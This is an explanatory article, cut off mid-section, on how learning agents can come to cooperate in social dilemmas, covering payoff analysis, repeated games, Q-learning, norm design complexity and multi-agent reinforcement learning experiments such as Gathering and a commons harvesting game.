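# How learning agents can be brought to cooperate and to hold prosocial norms

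## Social dilemmas, norms and learning agents

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, or fears to cooperate alone, though all do better if all cooperate. Boats that fish the same waters face this dilemma because each earns more by catching more, but the stock collapses if they all do so. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, so the same problem can arise among people, robots or computer programs. It becomes acute when several agents learn in a shared environment. If each adjusts its behaviour to its own results, they often settle into habits that leave them all worse off than cooperation would. Researchers in game theory, economics and machine learning study why this happens and what prevents it. Human groups have long relied on norms, which are shared patterns of approval and disapproval, and much of the research is about how artificial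 agents might come to hold norms too.

### A game for two

To cooperate is to act for the joint benefit at some cost or risk to oneself. To defect is to withhold that contribution. In the simplest case two agents, A and B, choose at the same moment. Cooperating costs the actor 1 and gives the other agent 3; defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. Writing c for the cost and b for the benefit, c = 1 and b = 3, and the payoffs are these:

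| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **A defects** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B cooperates, A earns 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A earns −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Whatever B does, A earns 1 more by defecting, which is the cost it saves by not cooperating. B is in the same position, so both defect and earn 0, although each would have earned 2 if both had cooperated.

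An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed, and an equilibrium is a set of policies where no agent gains by changing only its own. When this game is played for a single round, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950.

Some social dilemmas have a different payoff structure. Let R be the payoff to each agent when both cooperate, P the payoff when both defect, T the payoff to a lone defector and S the payoff to a lone cooperator. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) defines a two-action game as a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if T > R ("greed"), P > S ("fear") or both. The game above, with c = 1 and b = 3, has R = 2, P = 0, T = 3 and S =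 −1, so it meets the definition, with both greed and fear. In Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 4 each, a lone defector 3, a lone cooperator 0 and two defectors 1 each. An agent gains nothing by defecting against a cooperator, but defecting is safer if it doubts its partner. This difference affects which remedies work. A credible promise from B to cooperate is enough to solve Stag Hunt, but not the game above, where an agent certain of B's cooperation still earns more by defecting (3 rather than 2).

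### What repetition changes

When the same two agents meet repeatedly, B can make its next choice depend on A's last one. How much this affects A's choice depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which A multiplies a reward for each round it has to wait. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 counts as 1.8 now if it comes in the next round, and as 1.62 if it comes in the round after that. A reward of 2 in every round forever, starting now, adds up to 2/(1 − γ) = 20.

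Now suppose B plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying A's previous move. A earns 2/(1 − γ) if it always cooperates, and 3 in the first round and 0 afterwards if it always defects. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when 2/(1 − γ) ≥ 3, or γ ≥ 1/3. A could also defect once and then return to cooperating. It would gain 1 in the round it defects and lose 3 in the next, when it cooperates while B defects. This is better than always cooperating only if 1 > 3γ, so the threshold is again 1/3. For a general cost c and benefit b, the threshold is c/b.

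The argument holds only if the game has no known last round. If both agents know that round 100 is the last, neither has any future cooperation to protect in that round, so both defect. Their choices in round 99 then cannot affect round 100, so both defect there as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Repetition also permits cooperation without bringing it about. If B defects whatever happens, A can do no better than defect, so permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every value of γ. So does a form of turn-taking, once γ reaches 1/3: A cooperates in odd rounds and B in even ones, each under threat of permanent defection if it skips its turn. That yields 1 per round on average. The repeated game thus has equilibria worth 2, 1 and 0 a round, among many others, and nothing in the payoff table selects between them. (In larger games, merely computing a good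 one can be very hard.)

### Learning by trial and error

So far A has known both the payoffs and B's rule. A learning agent usually starts with neither. Reinforcement learning means adjusting a policy by trial and error so as to earn more reward, where the reward is a number the agent receives after each step. One standard method, Q-learning, has the agent keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step the agent corrects that estimate. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, give the correction as

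Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, "max" is the highest estimate among the actions available in s′, and α, the learning rate, sets how far the estimate moves.

In this example, α = 0.1, γ = 0.9, and the situation is what the two agents did in the last round. Both cooperated, and A's current estimates are 10 for cooperating again and 8 for defecting. A tries defecting while B cooperates, and earns 3. The new situation is "A defected, B cooperated", where A's best estimate is 5. The bracketed term is 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5, so the estimate for defecting moves from 8 to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 7.5 = 7.95. It falls even though 3 is the highest payoff in the table, because A's best estimate in the new situation is only 5. If A had cooperated, the bracketed term would have been 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, and the estimate for cooperating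 would have risen from 10 to 10.1.

A's final estimates depend on how B behaves. If B always plays tit-for-tat, the true values after a round in which both cooperated are 20 for cooperating and 18.3 for defecting, so a well-trained A cooperates. If B always cooperates, the values are 29 and 30, and A learns to exploit it. If B always defects, they are −1 and 0, and A learns to defect. The same learning rule produces cooperation only with the tit-for-tat partner, whose behaviour makes cooperating more valuable to A than defecting.

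Q-learning provably reaches the correct values when there are finitely many situations and actions and α follows a suitable schedule, but the proof assumes an environment with fixed rules. If B is also learning, its policy changes while A is still estimating how to respond. An independent learner ignores this, learning from its own rewards and treating all other agents as part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues describe this assumption as a kind of bounded rationality, in which agents do not reason about one another's learning.

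### Games with many steps

Outside the textbook, nobody faces two buttons marked "cooperate" and "defect". Researchers therefore work with Markov games, which extend the payoff table to many steps. A Markov game consists of

- a set of states in which the world can be;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and everyone's actions;
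- a reward function for each agent, and a discount factor.

Often each agent sees only part of the state. The single-round game above is the special case with one state.

Gathering, a game that Leibo and colleagues built, shows what the extension adds. Two agents move about a grid and collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. They can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from play for a while. The eight actions are stepping in four directions, turning left or right, firing and standing still, so there is no single action for "cooperate". Cooperativeness is instead a property of a whole policy, such as one that leaves the other agent in peace, and it comes in degrees. An agent has to learn both which strategy to adopt and how to carry it out. To test whether such a game is a dilemma, researchers play cooperative and defecting policies against each other and check whether the long-run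 rewards satisfy the inequalities for R, P, T and S.

Du and colleagues classify multi-agent problems by how the agents' rewards relate. Agents may share one reward, as a team; their rewards may sum to zero, so that one's gain is another's loss; or each may have its own reward, which partly aligns and partly conflicts with the others'. Only some problems in this third, mixed class are social dilemmas. In an example from the review, footballers who earn a bonus for each goal have mixed motives, since a player may shoot when a pass would be better, yet scoring still helps the team. If the opposing manager offers a larger bonus for the first own goal, the players are in a social dilemma.

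### Conventions and norms

Driving on the same side of the road as everyone else is a convention. Drivers do not much care which side they use, provided that everyone uses the same one, so they follow the others without any threat. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) define conventions as patterns of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. These patterns could have been different, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes conventions as "up to us". David Lewis gave the classic analysis of conventions in 1969.

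Computer scientists have sometimes used "convention" more broadly. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, call any restriction on the agents' available actions a social law, and a social law that leaves a single action a convention. By this definition, "always cooperate" is a convention for the prisoner's dilemma. It is also rational to accept, because in the game with c = 1 and b = 3 it raises the payoff an agent can guarantee itself from 0 to 2. But the definition assumes a central authority that guarantees compliance once everyone has agreed. Without the authority, each agent again gains 1 by breaking the rule, whereas a driver who breaks the rule of the road risks a collision. It is safer to keep "convention" for patterns that each agent wants to follow as long as the others do.

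A norm can sustain cooperation without such an authority. It is a shared pattern of approving and disapproving of behaviour, upheld by how group members respond. A sanction is a response that leaves someone worse off for disapproved behaviour, such as a fine, a refusal to trade or a cold look. Leibo and colleagues use "sanction" more broadly, for any utterance or act that conveys approval or disapproval, including gossip that never reaches its target but changes how the listeners behave. On their account, the pattern of sanctioning is itself a convention, so no individual can change a norm alone.

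A norm is prosocial if following it makes the group better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* lists honesty, loyalty, reciprocity and promise keeping among the cooperative norms, and reports the hypothesis that such norms emerge in small, close-knit groups whose members keep meeting. Other norms are arbitrary. For example, a group may disapprove of wearing the wrong colour to a funeral, although the colour has no material effect on anyone. Norms can also be harmful, and sanctions stabilise harmful norms just as well. So an agent that has learned to do whatever its group approves of has learned the group's norms, but whether it has learned to cooperate depends on what those norms are.

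### How a norm alters a game

A norm can change the payoffs so that cooperation becomes stable. Suppose a group fines an agent 2 for defecting against a cooperator. A lone defector now nets 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Any fine above 1 would have this effect. Mutual defection draws no fine and remains an equilibrium because a lone cooperator still gets −1, so the fine removes greed but not fear, in the terms used earlier.

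A norm can also select one equilibrium among several. With the fine at 2, let p be the probability A assigns to B's cooperating. A's expected payoff is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 from cooperating and p from defecting, so A does better to cooperate when p is above 1/2. For a fine of size f the threshold is 1/f, so a fine of 4 lowers it to 1/4. A norm that everyone knows to be in force can raise p above the threshold, and then each agent's cooperation confirms what the others expected. In the repeated game, a norm can select the cooperative equilibrium without a fine by making tit for tat the expected way to play.

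Expectations of this kind are central to Bicchieri and Sontuoso's *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, which treats social norms as regularities of behaviour in mixed-motive games. These norms rest on conditional preferences, meaning that people want to comply if they believe that others do and that others expect it of them. The paper distinguishes norms from social preferences, such as a stable taste for fairness, which a person carries from one setting to the next. An agent that cooperates only because of a norm may well stop when it moves to a group without one. Somebody also has to impose the fines, and if doing so lowers an agent's own payoff, it can cooperate but leave the sanctioning to others. Such an agent is a second-order free-rider, and the group then faces a second dilemma in addition to the first.

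### A short history

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a tournament of the prisoner's dilemma, repeated for 200 rounds per match. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won both that tournament and a second one, even though it can never outscore the partner it is playing. In 1986 Axelrod turned to norms, simulating populations whose members could punish defectors and also punish those who let a defection pass. Computer scientists approached norms as designers. Shoham and Tennenholtz first worked on social laws drawn up in advance, then in 1997 asked how a convention could arise among agents that each follow a simple rule, roughly to use the action that has so far earned the most in total. They proved that the rule leads to a rational convention in a certain class of games, and ran simulations to see how memory and the frequency of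 updating affect the speed. A decade later, Sen and Airiau's *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* had agents learn from encounters with many different partners and studied whether a whole population would converge on one of several equally good patterns. Both lines of work dealt mainly with coordination problems, in which agents had little temptation to defect. In 2017 Leibo and colleagues put agents with deep neural networks into many-step dilemmas, and a large literature followed. Du and colleagues sort its methods into concern for others' rewards, influence on others' behaviour, reputation and norms, and contracts. The newest populations consist of agents built on large language models, which have absorbed many norms from human text before they first meet, whereas earlier learners began with none.

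## Why cooperation is hard to compute

In the game with c = 1 and b = 3, two patient agents can cooperate by both playing tit for tat. Larger groups and games with many steps rarely have such a simple solution. How hard it is to find a solution depends on who has to find it. A designer may choose norms for agents that will obey them, someone who knows the whole game may compute an equilibrium in which the agents cooperate, or the agents may have to reach such an equilibrium by learning, each from its own rewards. Discussions of cooperation often don't distinguish these problems, even though one can be easy in a game where another is infeasible.

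### Measures of difficulty

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size in the worst case. Going from n = 20 to n = 40 multiplies the work by 8 if a method takes n³ steps, and by about a million if it takes 2ⁿ. Methods whose steps grow no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³, run in "polynomial time" and count as efficient. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in that class, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

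| Class | Meaning | For someone with a real system |
|---|---|---|
| P | A polynomial-time method exists | Large cases are usually feasible |
| NP-complete | A proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time way to find one in every case | Testing a given norm is cheap; searching for one may work on small or well-structured systems, without a guarantee |
| PPAD-complete | A solution always exists, but nobody knows a polynomial-time way to find it in every case | There is an equilibrium, but a program may take impossibly long to reach it |
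| EXPTIME-complete | Provably, no polynomial-time method exists | Better programming cannot remove the growth, so the designer has to simplify the model |

### Designing norms for a group

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered robots that move about an n by n grid and must not collide. One law they proposed makes every robot follow the same snaking path through all the points on the grid. The robots never collide, but on a 100 by 100 grid a robot may travel almost 10,000 steps to reach the point next to it. A subtler law lays one-way roads over the grid and relies on robots that can sense their neighbours. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, each can reach its goal in roughly 2n more steps than it would need alone.

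Shoham and Tennenholtz's general version gives each agent a set of states and a set of actions. A social law forbids certain actions in certain states. The designer marks some states as "focal", meaning that agents may have to start from or reach them. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a permitted plan for reaching any other, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. Each ban makes agents more predictable to one another but also leaves them with fewer options. They proved that finding a useful law, or establishing that there is none, is NP-complete.

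The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a problem of law design. The puzzle is to find a setting of the variables that satisfies every condition in a list, such as "x is true or y is true or z is false". In the matching system, an agent has to pass through a chain of states, one per condition. The action "x true" moves it forward only if the law forbids the action "x false", so finding a useful law means solving the puzzle. With 50 variables there are 2⁵⁰ settings, about a million billion, and no known method always avoids this kind of growth.

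Real systems often have structure that makes the problem easier. If a robot's state splits into components such as location, orientation and arm position, and only a few laws apply to each component, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. The same is true if each state allows few transitions and three other restrictions hold: there are few focal states, plans are short, and a plan always leads through the same sequence of states. Dropping any one of these three makes the problem NP-complete again. The designer also computes the law only once, before the system starts, so a long computation may be acceptable.

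A designer may have records of behaviour instead of a model. For example, a city that wants fewer collisions needs a norm about something drivers directly choose, such as speed, because they do not directly choose whether to collide. In *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) studied norms of the form "once C holds, do not do P until D". They looked for a norm that agents broke in every recorded run that ended badly and in none of the others. Finding one is NP-complete, and so is finding the smallest change to an existing norm that makes it fit the records. Sometimes no such norm exists, for example when a good run and a bad run pass through the same states in the same order and differ only in that the bad run stays in the first state one step longer.

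Norms that change with circumstances are harder still. Suppose a workshop makes one item at a time for two customers who keep ordering. A permanent ban on serving one of them leaves that customer waiting forever, and with no ban the workshop may always serve the same one. A norm that depends on whose turn it is solves the problem. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, proved that finding such changing norms is EXPTIME-complete, whereas finding fixed ones is NP-complete. They also considered a newcomer that has to work out which norms are in force. Checking whether it will eventually succeed however it behaves takes polynomial time. Checking whether it could succeed by choosing its actions well is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

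Shi and Naumov (2025) proved in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* that finding the smallest set of bans that prevents a disaster is NP-hard, even when agents act only once. In their example, three factories each dump waste once every three days, and the fish die if all three dump on the same day. Assigning each factory its own day takes six bans, but barring one factory on each day takes only three. Efficient methods can approximate the smallest set. One textbook method picks a disaster that is still possible, bans every action in it, and repeats. With three factories, it never uses more than three times the necessary number of bans. But in this example it would use nine and forbid all dumping, so an approximation guarantee can be of little practical use.

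Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that agents obey the laws they are given. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that when each agent has a different designer, some laws may be irrational for an agent to follow. Whoever designs the laws then needs ones that agents will follow out of self-interest, which means finding an equilibrium.

### Computing a cooperative equilibrium

An agent's threat value is the highest average payoff it can secure when all the others act to minimize that payoff. In the running example this is 0 for both agents, because each can hold the other to 0 by always defecting, and the other can guarantee itself 0 by defecting too. The folk theorem applies to games that patient agents repeat forever. It guarantees an equilibrium for any combination of average payoffs that some schedule of actions would produce, provided that each agent gets more than its threat value. In this equilibrium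 the agents follow the schedule, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold that agent to its threat value from then on.

Mutual cooperation always qualifies in a two-agent, two-action social dilemma, because R is by definition greater than both P and S, and an agent whose partner defects gets at most the larger of those two. But many other outcomes also qualify. Suppose A cooperates in every round and B only in every second round. A earns 2 and −1 alternately, an average of 0.5, while B averages 2.5. A would like better terms, but it gets 0 if it breaks the schedule. There can be infinitely many such equilibria, and the theorem gives no reason to choose one over another. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2012) calls the possibility of infinitely many equilibria a conceptual drawback of the theorem.

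For two agents, a program can make the choice and compute the result in polynomial time. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, showed how to do this for repeated payoff tables, and Munoz de Cote and Littman extended the method to games with many steps. Their version looks for the outcome that makes the smaller of the two agents' gains over their threat values as large as possible:

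1. Compute each agent's threat value, and the policy with which the other can hold it there. In the running example these are 0 and "always defect".
2. Find the best possible outcome for each agent. A's is 3 for itself and −1 for B; B's is the reverse.
3. Choose weights that give those two outcomes the same score. Here the weights are a half each, and both outcomes score 1. Then find the joint policy with the highest weighted score, as if a single planner controlled both agents. Mutual cooperation scores 2.
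4. If the new outcome still favours one agent, put it in place of that agent's best outcome and repeat step 3. In the example it favours neither, so the search stops.
5. Return the joint policy with the threats attached. If the agents have nothing to gain over their threat values, return their defensive policies instead.

Each repetition at least halves the area of possible payoffs left to search, so the program needs few of them.

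Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007), in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, proved that with three agents rather than two, even computing the threat values is NP-hard. Two agents who punish a third must coordinate their strategies but randomise independently. In the game used in the proof, the two punishers each pick a place on a map and a colour for it, and the victim tries to guess one of the places. The victim also wins if the punishers' colours clash. If three colours suffice for a map of 10 places, the punishers can hold the victim to a payoff of 0.1. Otherwise the victim gets at least 0.1033. Computing the harshest punishment accurately would therefore solve the colouring problem, which is NP-complete.

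An equilibrium need not use the harshest punishment, so this alone does not show that equilibria are hard to find. Borgs and colleagues therefore took a single-round game between two agents, where finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and added a "kibitzer", an onlooker who offers advice. In each round the kibitzer names one of the two agents and suggests another action. If that action would have earned the agent 5 more in the original game, the agent pays the kibitzer 5; if it would have earned 5 less, the kibitzer pays the agent 5. There are no other payoffs. The kibitzer can profit whenever one of the two agents had a better action available, so they can prevent this only by playing an equilibrium of the original game. Repeating the game forever does not make an equilibrium easier to find, because every agent's threat value is 0 and the payoffs always sum to 0, so the agents have no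 future gains to promise or withhold. An efficient method for finding equilibria in all repeated three-agent games would thus give an efficient randomised method for every problem in PPAD, and most researchers believe that no such method exists.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accepted the proof but disputed its conclusion. Under their assumptions, a polynomial-time method does find an equilibrium for three or more agents. Both papers allow approximate equilibria, in which an agent may still gain a very small amount by departing, so the difference lies elsewhere:

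- Halpern and colleagues treat the agents as polynomial-time programs, and require only that no such program can gain by departing. Borgs and colleagues allowed departures that take unlimited computation.
- Their agents keep a limited private memory from round to round, in which they can store the results of earlier coin tosses.
- They assume that secure public-key encryption exists.

In the construction by Halpern and colleagues, agents start by repeating an agreed sequence of actions. If one of them departs from it, the others use their moves in the game to send one another encrypted messages that establish a shared secret random number. They use this number to generate coordinated random choices that the offender cannot predict. This lets them punish as if they were one agent, which makes the harshest joint punishment easy to compute. Punishing forever may leave the punishers worse off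 than not punishing, in which case the threat would not be credible. Halpern and colleagues therefore also built a version with punishments of limited length, in which carrying out the threat is approximately in each agent's interest.

Software agents have limited computing power and private memory, so these assumptions suit them better than those of Borgs and colleagues. But the method works only if someone gives all the agents the same elaborate protocol. Separate learners seem unlikely to discover encrypted punishment by trial and error.

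### Reaching cooperation by learning

Often nobody can give every agent its part of an equilibrium. Shoham and Tennenholtz mention a plan for about 100 robots in a building at Stanford, each programmed by a different member of the department. They add that robots come and go, and that nobody would want to reprogram all of them each time. Two delivery companies whose vehicles share a street may be unable to show each other their rewards or policies, because these are trade secrets. These are practical reasons for decentralised learning, in which each agent learns on its own. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, add that the total computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents, and that engineers can often reuse methods designed for a single learner.

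Each learner's best policy can change as the other learns. Suppose B always answers cooperation with cooperation, but forgives a defection with probability q. By cooperating now, A gives up 1 and raises B's chance of cooperating in the next round from q to 1. With γ = 0.9, that increase is worth 0.9 × 3 × (1 − q) to A, so A should cooperate as long as q is below about 0.63. If B experiments and moves from q = 0.6 to q = 0.7, A's best reply changes from the cooperation it had learned to defection.

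Having many equilibria makes this worse, because each agent may learn its part of a different one. Suppose A has learned to cooperate until its partner defects and then defect forever, while B has learned to take turns cooperating, with A going first. In round 1, B defects because it is A's turn to cooperate. A treats this as a breach and defects from round 2 on. In round 3, B expects A to cooperate but sees it defect, so B also defects from then on. Each agent has learned its part of an equilibrium worth 2 or 1 per round, but both earn 0 from round 3 on.

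The number of possible rules also grows very quickly with memory. An agent that remembers only the last round can face four situations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rules for assigning an action to each (leaving aside the opening move). With two rounds of memory there are 16 situations and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules. With three there are 64 situations and 2⁶⁴ rules, or about 18 billion billion. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need more than 500 years. The rules by which observers assign reputations multiply in a similar way. Learners do not try every rule. A Q-learner with three rounds of memory keeps a table of just 128 estimates, one for each action in each situation. But the table also quadruples in size with each further round, and the agent has to visit every situation often enough to learn what each action leads to.

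Another difficulty is delayed credit. Cooperating lowers A's payoff by 1 at once, and any benefit comes later, through B's response. A common measure of learning, regret, leaves out this benefit. It compares what an agent earned with what the best fixed action would have earned against the other agents' actual moves. If A and B both play tit for tat for 100 rounds, A earns 200. Always defecting against B's 100 cooperative moves would have earned A 300, so A's regret is 100. In fact B would have retaliated, and A would have earned 3. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same dilemma to show that two learners who keep this regret low end in mutual defection, even though tit for tat is an equilibrium of the repeated game. The paper proposes a measure that takes the other agent's responses into account, by which two tit-for-tat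 players do well. In games such as Stag Hunt, learners that minimised this measure could reach more cooperative outcomes. However, it is harder to minimise, and agents can keep it low only if there are limits on how much their behaviour depends on the distant past.

### What Foster, Golowich and Kakade proved

In games with a single state, regret has an attractive property. If every agent independently runs a suitable learning method, each one's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and their average behaviour approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint plan, possibly based on a shared random signal, from which no agent would gain by committing in advance to some other policy. Foster and colleagues asked whether anything similar is possible in Markov games, which the agents play in episodes of many steps. They measured regret against the best single policy for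 all the episodes, including policies that react to what has happened so far in the episode. They proved three results:

- **Two agents whose actions depend only on the current state and step.** Unless every PPAD problem has a polynomial-time solution, no polynomial-time algorithm can always produce a sequence of separate policies for the agents that keeps each one's regret growing more slowly than the number of episodes.
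- **Three agents whose actions may depend on the history.** The same holds unless every PPAD problem has a randomised polynomial-time solution.
- **Many agents in an unknown game.** Any algorithm, however much computing power it has, needs a number of observations that grows exponentially with the number of agents, unless it runs for exponentially many episodes.

The first two results hold even if the algorithm knows the game and controls all the agents. The task is hard because the agents must randomise separately in each episode, not because they communicate poorly. An existing method called V-learning drops this requirement. Its agents first learn independently, then use shared random numbers to combine what they have learned into a coarse correlated equilibrium, all in polynomial time. Foster and colleagues left open whether the problem is also hard for two agents whose actions may depend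 on the history.

Low regret does not imply cooperation. Two agents that always defect in the running example have no regret, since neither could have earned more than 0 against the other's policy. The theorems rule out a general guarantee that independent learners can efficiently reach even this weak kind of equilibrium, and such a guarantee would not ensure that they cooperate.

### Whether the worst case matters

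The theorems describe the worst case, which may rarely arise in practice. Tit for tat is enough to sustain cooperation in the two-agent game, and it is one of only 16 rules with one round of memory. The hard games in the proofs are artificial. In the basic kibitzer game, the agents have nothing to gain from cooperating, though Borgs and colleagues note that a larger version gives them something to gain and is still hard. None of the theorems shows that fishing fleets or delivery vehicles face such games.

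The objection is convincing for two agents that meet repeatedly and can see each other's actions, but it is much weaker for groups. Suppose five agents can each contribute 1 to produce a benefit of 3, which all five share equally. If everyone contributes, each nets 2. If one agent stops, it gets 2.4 and the other four get 1.4 each. The four can retaliate only by withholding their own contributions, which hurts each other as well as the defector, and if they all do so everyone falls to 0. A single mistake can therefore end cooperation for the whole group. Retaliation aimed only at the defector would avoid this, but the agents would need a way to identify the defector, a sanction that affects no one else, and an agent willing to give up some of its own payoff to impose it.

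## Setting up the dilemma and seeing what ordinary learning does

Before trying a sanction or any other remedy, an experimenter has to establish that the game is a social dilemma, and then find out what agents do in it without help. Otherwise the experimenter may credit the remedy with cooperation that ordinary learning would have produced anyway, or blame it for defection that was best for everyone.

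### Checking the payoffs

Leibo and colleagues use four inequalities to test a two-action game. R is each agent's payoff when both cooperate, and P when both defect. T is the payoff to a lone defector, and S to a lone cooperator.

| Condition | What it rules out | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| R > P | Games where mutual cooperation is no better than mutual defection | 2 > 0 |
| R > S | Games where a cooperator does not mind if its partner defects | 2 > −1 |
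| 2R > T + S | Games where taking turns to exploit each other pays as well as cooperating | 4 > 2 |
| T > R or P > S | Games where nobody has a reason to defect | 3 > 2 and 0 > −1 |

When cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, T − R and P − S both equal c, and the test for a dilemma reduces to b > c > 0. If b were 0.8 and c were 1, two cooperators would each lose 0.2 per round, so agents would be right to learn to defect.

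The group version has a similar test. Suppose n agents can each pay 1 into a pool, and the game multiplies the pool by f and shares it equally. Each agent then gets back f/n from its own contribution. This is a dilemma only if f lies between 1 and n (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024, *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*). In the earlier example of five agents, f is 3, so a contributor gets back only 0.6. With f = 6 it would get back 1.2, so every agent would gain by contributing, whatever the others did, and a low rate of contribution would point to poor learning. Orzan and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games with many values of f and added random noise to each agent's observation of f. The noise reduced contributions both in the dilemmas and in games where contributing was in the agents' own interest. An experimenter who sees little cooperation should therefore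 check whether the agents could tell which game they were playing.

### Dilemmas with many steps

In Gathering, the game in which two agents collect apples and can knock each other out of play with a beam, no one can read R, P, T and S off the rules. Leibo and colleagues estimated them from trained agents:

1. Choose a measurable behaviour that separates cooperation from defection. For Gathering they used the rate at which an agent fires its beam while both agents are in play.
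2. Train agents in conditions that produce different amounts of it. Plentiful apples and short knockouts gave peaceful policies, while scarce apples and long knockouts gave aggressive ones.
3. Pair the policies in every combination, play an episode of 1,000 steps, and enter the rewards in a two-by-two table. Repeat with new pairs until the averages settle.
4. Check the table against the four inequalities.

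A game that passes this test is a sequential social dilemma. The result depends on both the game and the chosen policies, because the experimenter decides how much firing counts as defection, and a moderately aggressive policy may be classed as neither cooperative nor defecting.

The 2017 experiments trained small neural networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 units, in Gathering for 40 million steps. Most versions that passed the test were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed came from the chance to take every apple while the rival was away. Fear arose because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never had time alone with the apples, whereas two aggressive agents each had some because they tended to knock each other out in turn.

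Their second game, Wolfpack, has two wolves chasing prey. When one wolf touches the prey, each wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Some pairs learned to meet first and hunt together. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Depending on the settings, Wolfpack's payoff table was that of a prisoner's dilemma, a Stag Hunt or a game of Chicken. Chicken has greed without fear, because a lone cooperator still does better than either player does when both defect.

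Even when Gathering and Wolfpack had the same kind of payoff table, larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to which behaviour is harder to learn in each game. In Gathering, an agent has to aim at a moving rival to defect, but it can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring the rival. In Wolfpack, hunting together takes coordination that hunting alone does not. A payoff table omits this difference, so an experimenter who tests a remedy in only one such game may be measuring how easy cooperation is to learn in that game.

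### Measuring how a group fares

With more than two agents, a single agent's reward is a poor measure of how the group is doing. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced four measures that later work often reports. For N agents in an episode of L steps, let gᵢ be the total reward of agent i.

- **Efficiency** is the group's reward per step, (g₁ + … + g_N)/L.
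- **Equality** is 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |gᵢ − gⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ gᵢ). It equals 1 if all agents earn the same and 1/N if one agent earns everything.
- **Sustainability** is the average step at which agents collect their rewards. It falls if they use up the resource early.
- **Peace** is the average number of agents in play at each step, leaving out those that a rival has knocked out.

If A cooperates in every round of the running example and B cooperates in every second round, A averages 0.5 per round and B averages 2.5. Efficiency is 3 per round, out of a possible 4, and equality is 1 − 4/12, or about 0.67. If both always defect, the total is 0 and equality is undefined. The equality formula suits games in which rewards are never negative and at least one player earns a positive reward.

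The four measures can move in different directions, as they did in the commons game that Perolat and colleagues built. Apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch picked bare stays bare until the episode ends. Agents can fire a beam that takes a rival out of play for 25 steps. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. A group of independent learners went through three phases:

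| Phase | Training episodes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Naivety | Up to about 900 | Agents moved almost at random at first, and apples stayed plentiful |
| Tragedy | About 900 to 1,500 | Agents became skilled at harvesting and stripped the map about halfway through each episode |
| Maturity | From about 1,500 | Agents fired at one another more and more, and the apples recovered |

At their lowest point, the trained agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. In the third phase, efficiency and sustainability rose slightly above their original levels, but peace fell. The agents were knocking one another out with the beam, and the apples recovered because fewer agents were left to pick them, not because the agents had learned restraint. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the group harvested much less sustainably. In another experiment,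 they gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent drove the others out of a territory, harvested there without exhausting it, and earned more than they did. Inequality also rose on maps with areas that an agent could defend.

### When ordinary learners defect

In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) found that Q-learning agents learned to play the repeated game optimally against a fixed tit-for-tat partner but had difficulty when the partner was also learning. Agents that could use a longer history did better.

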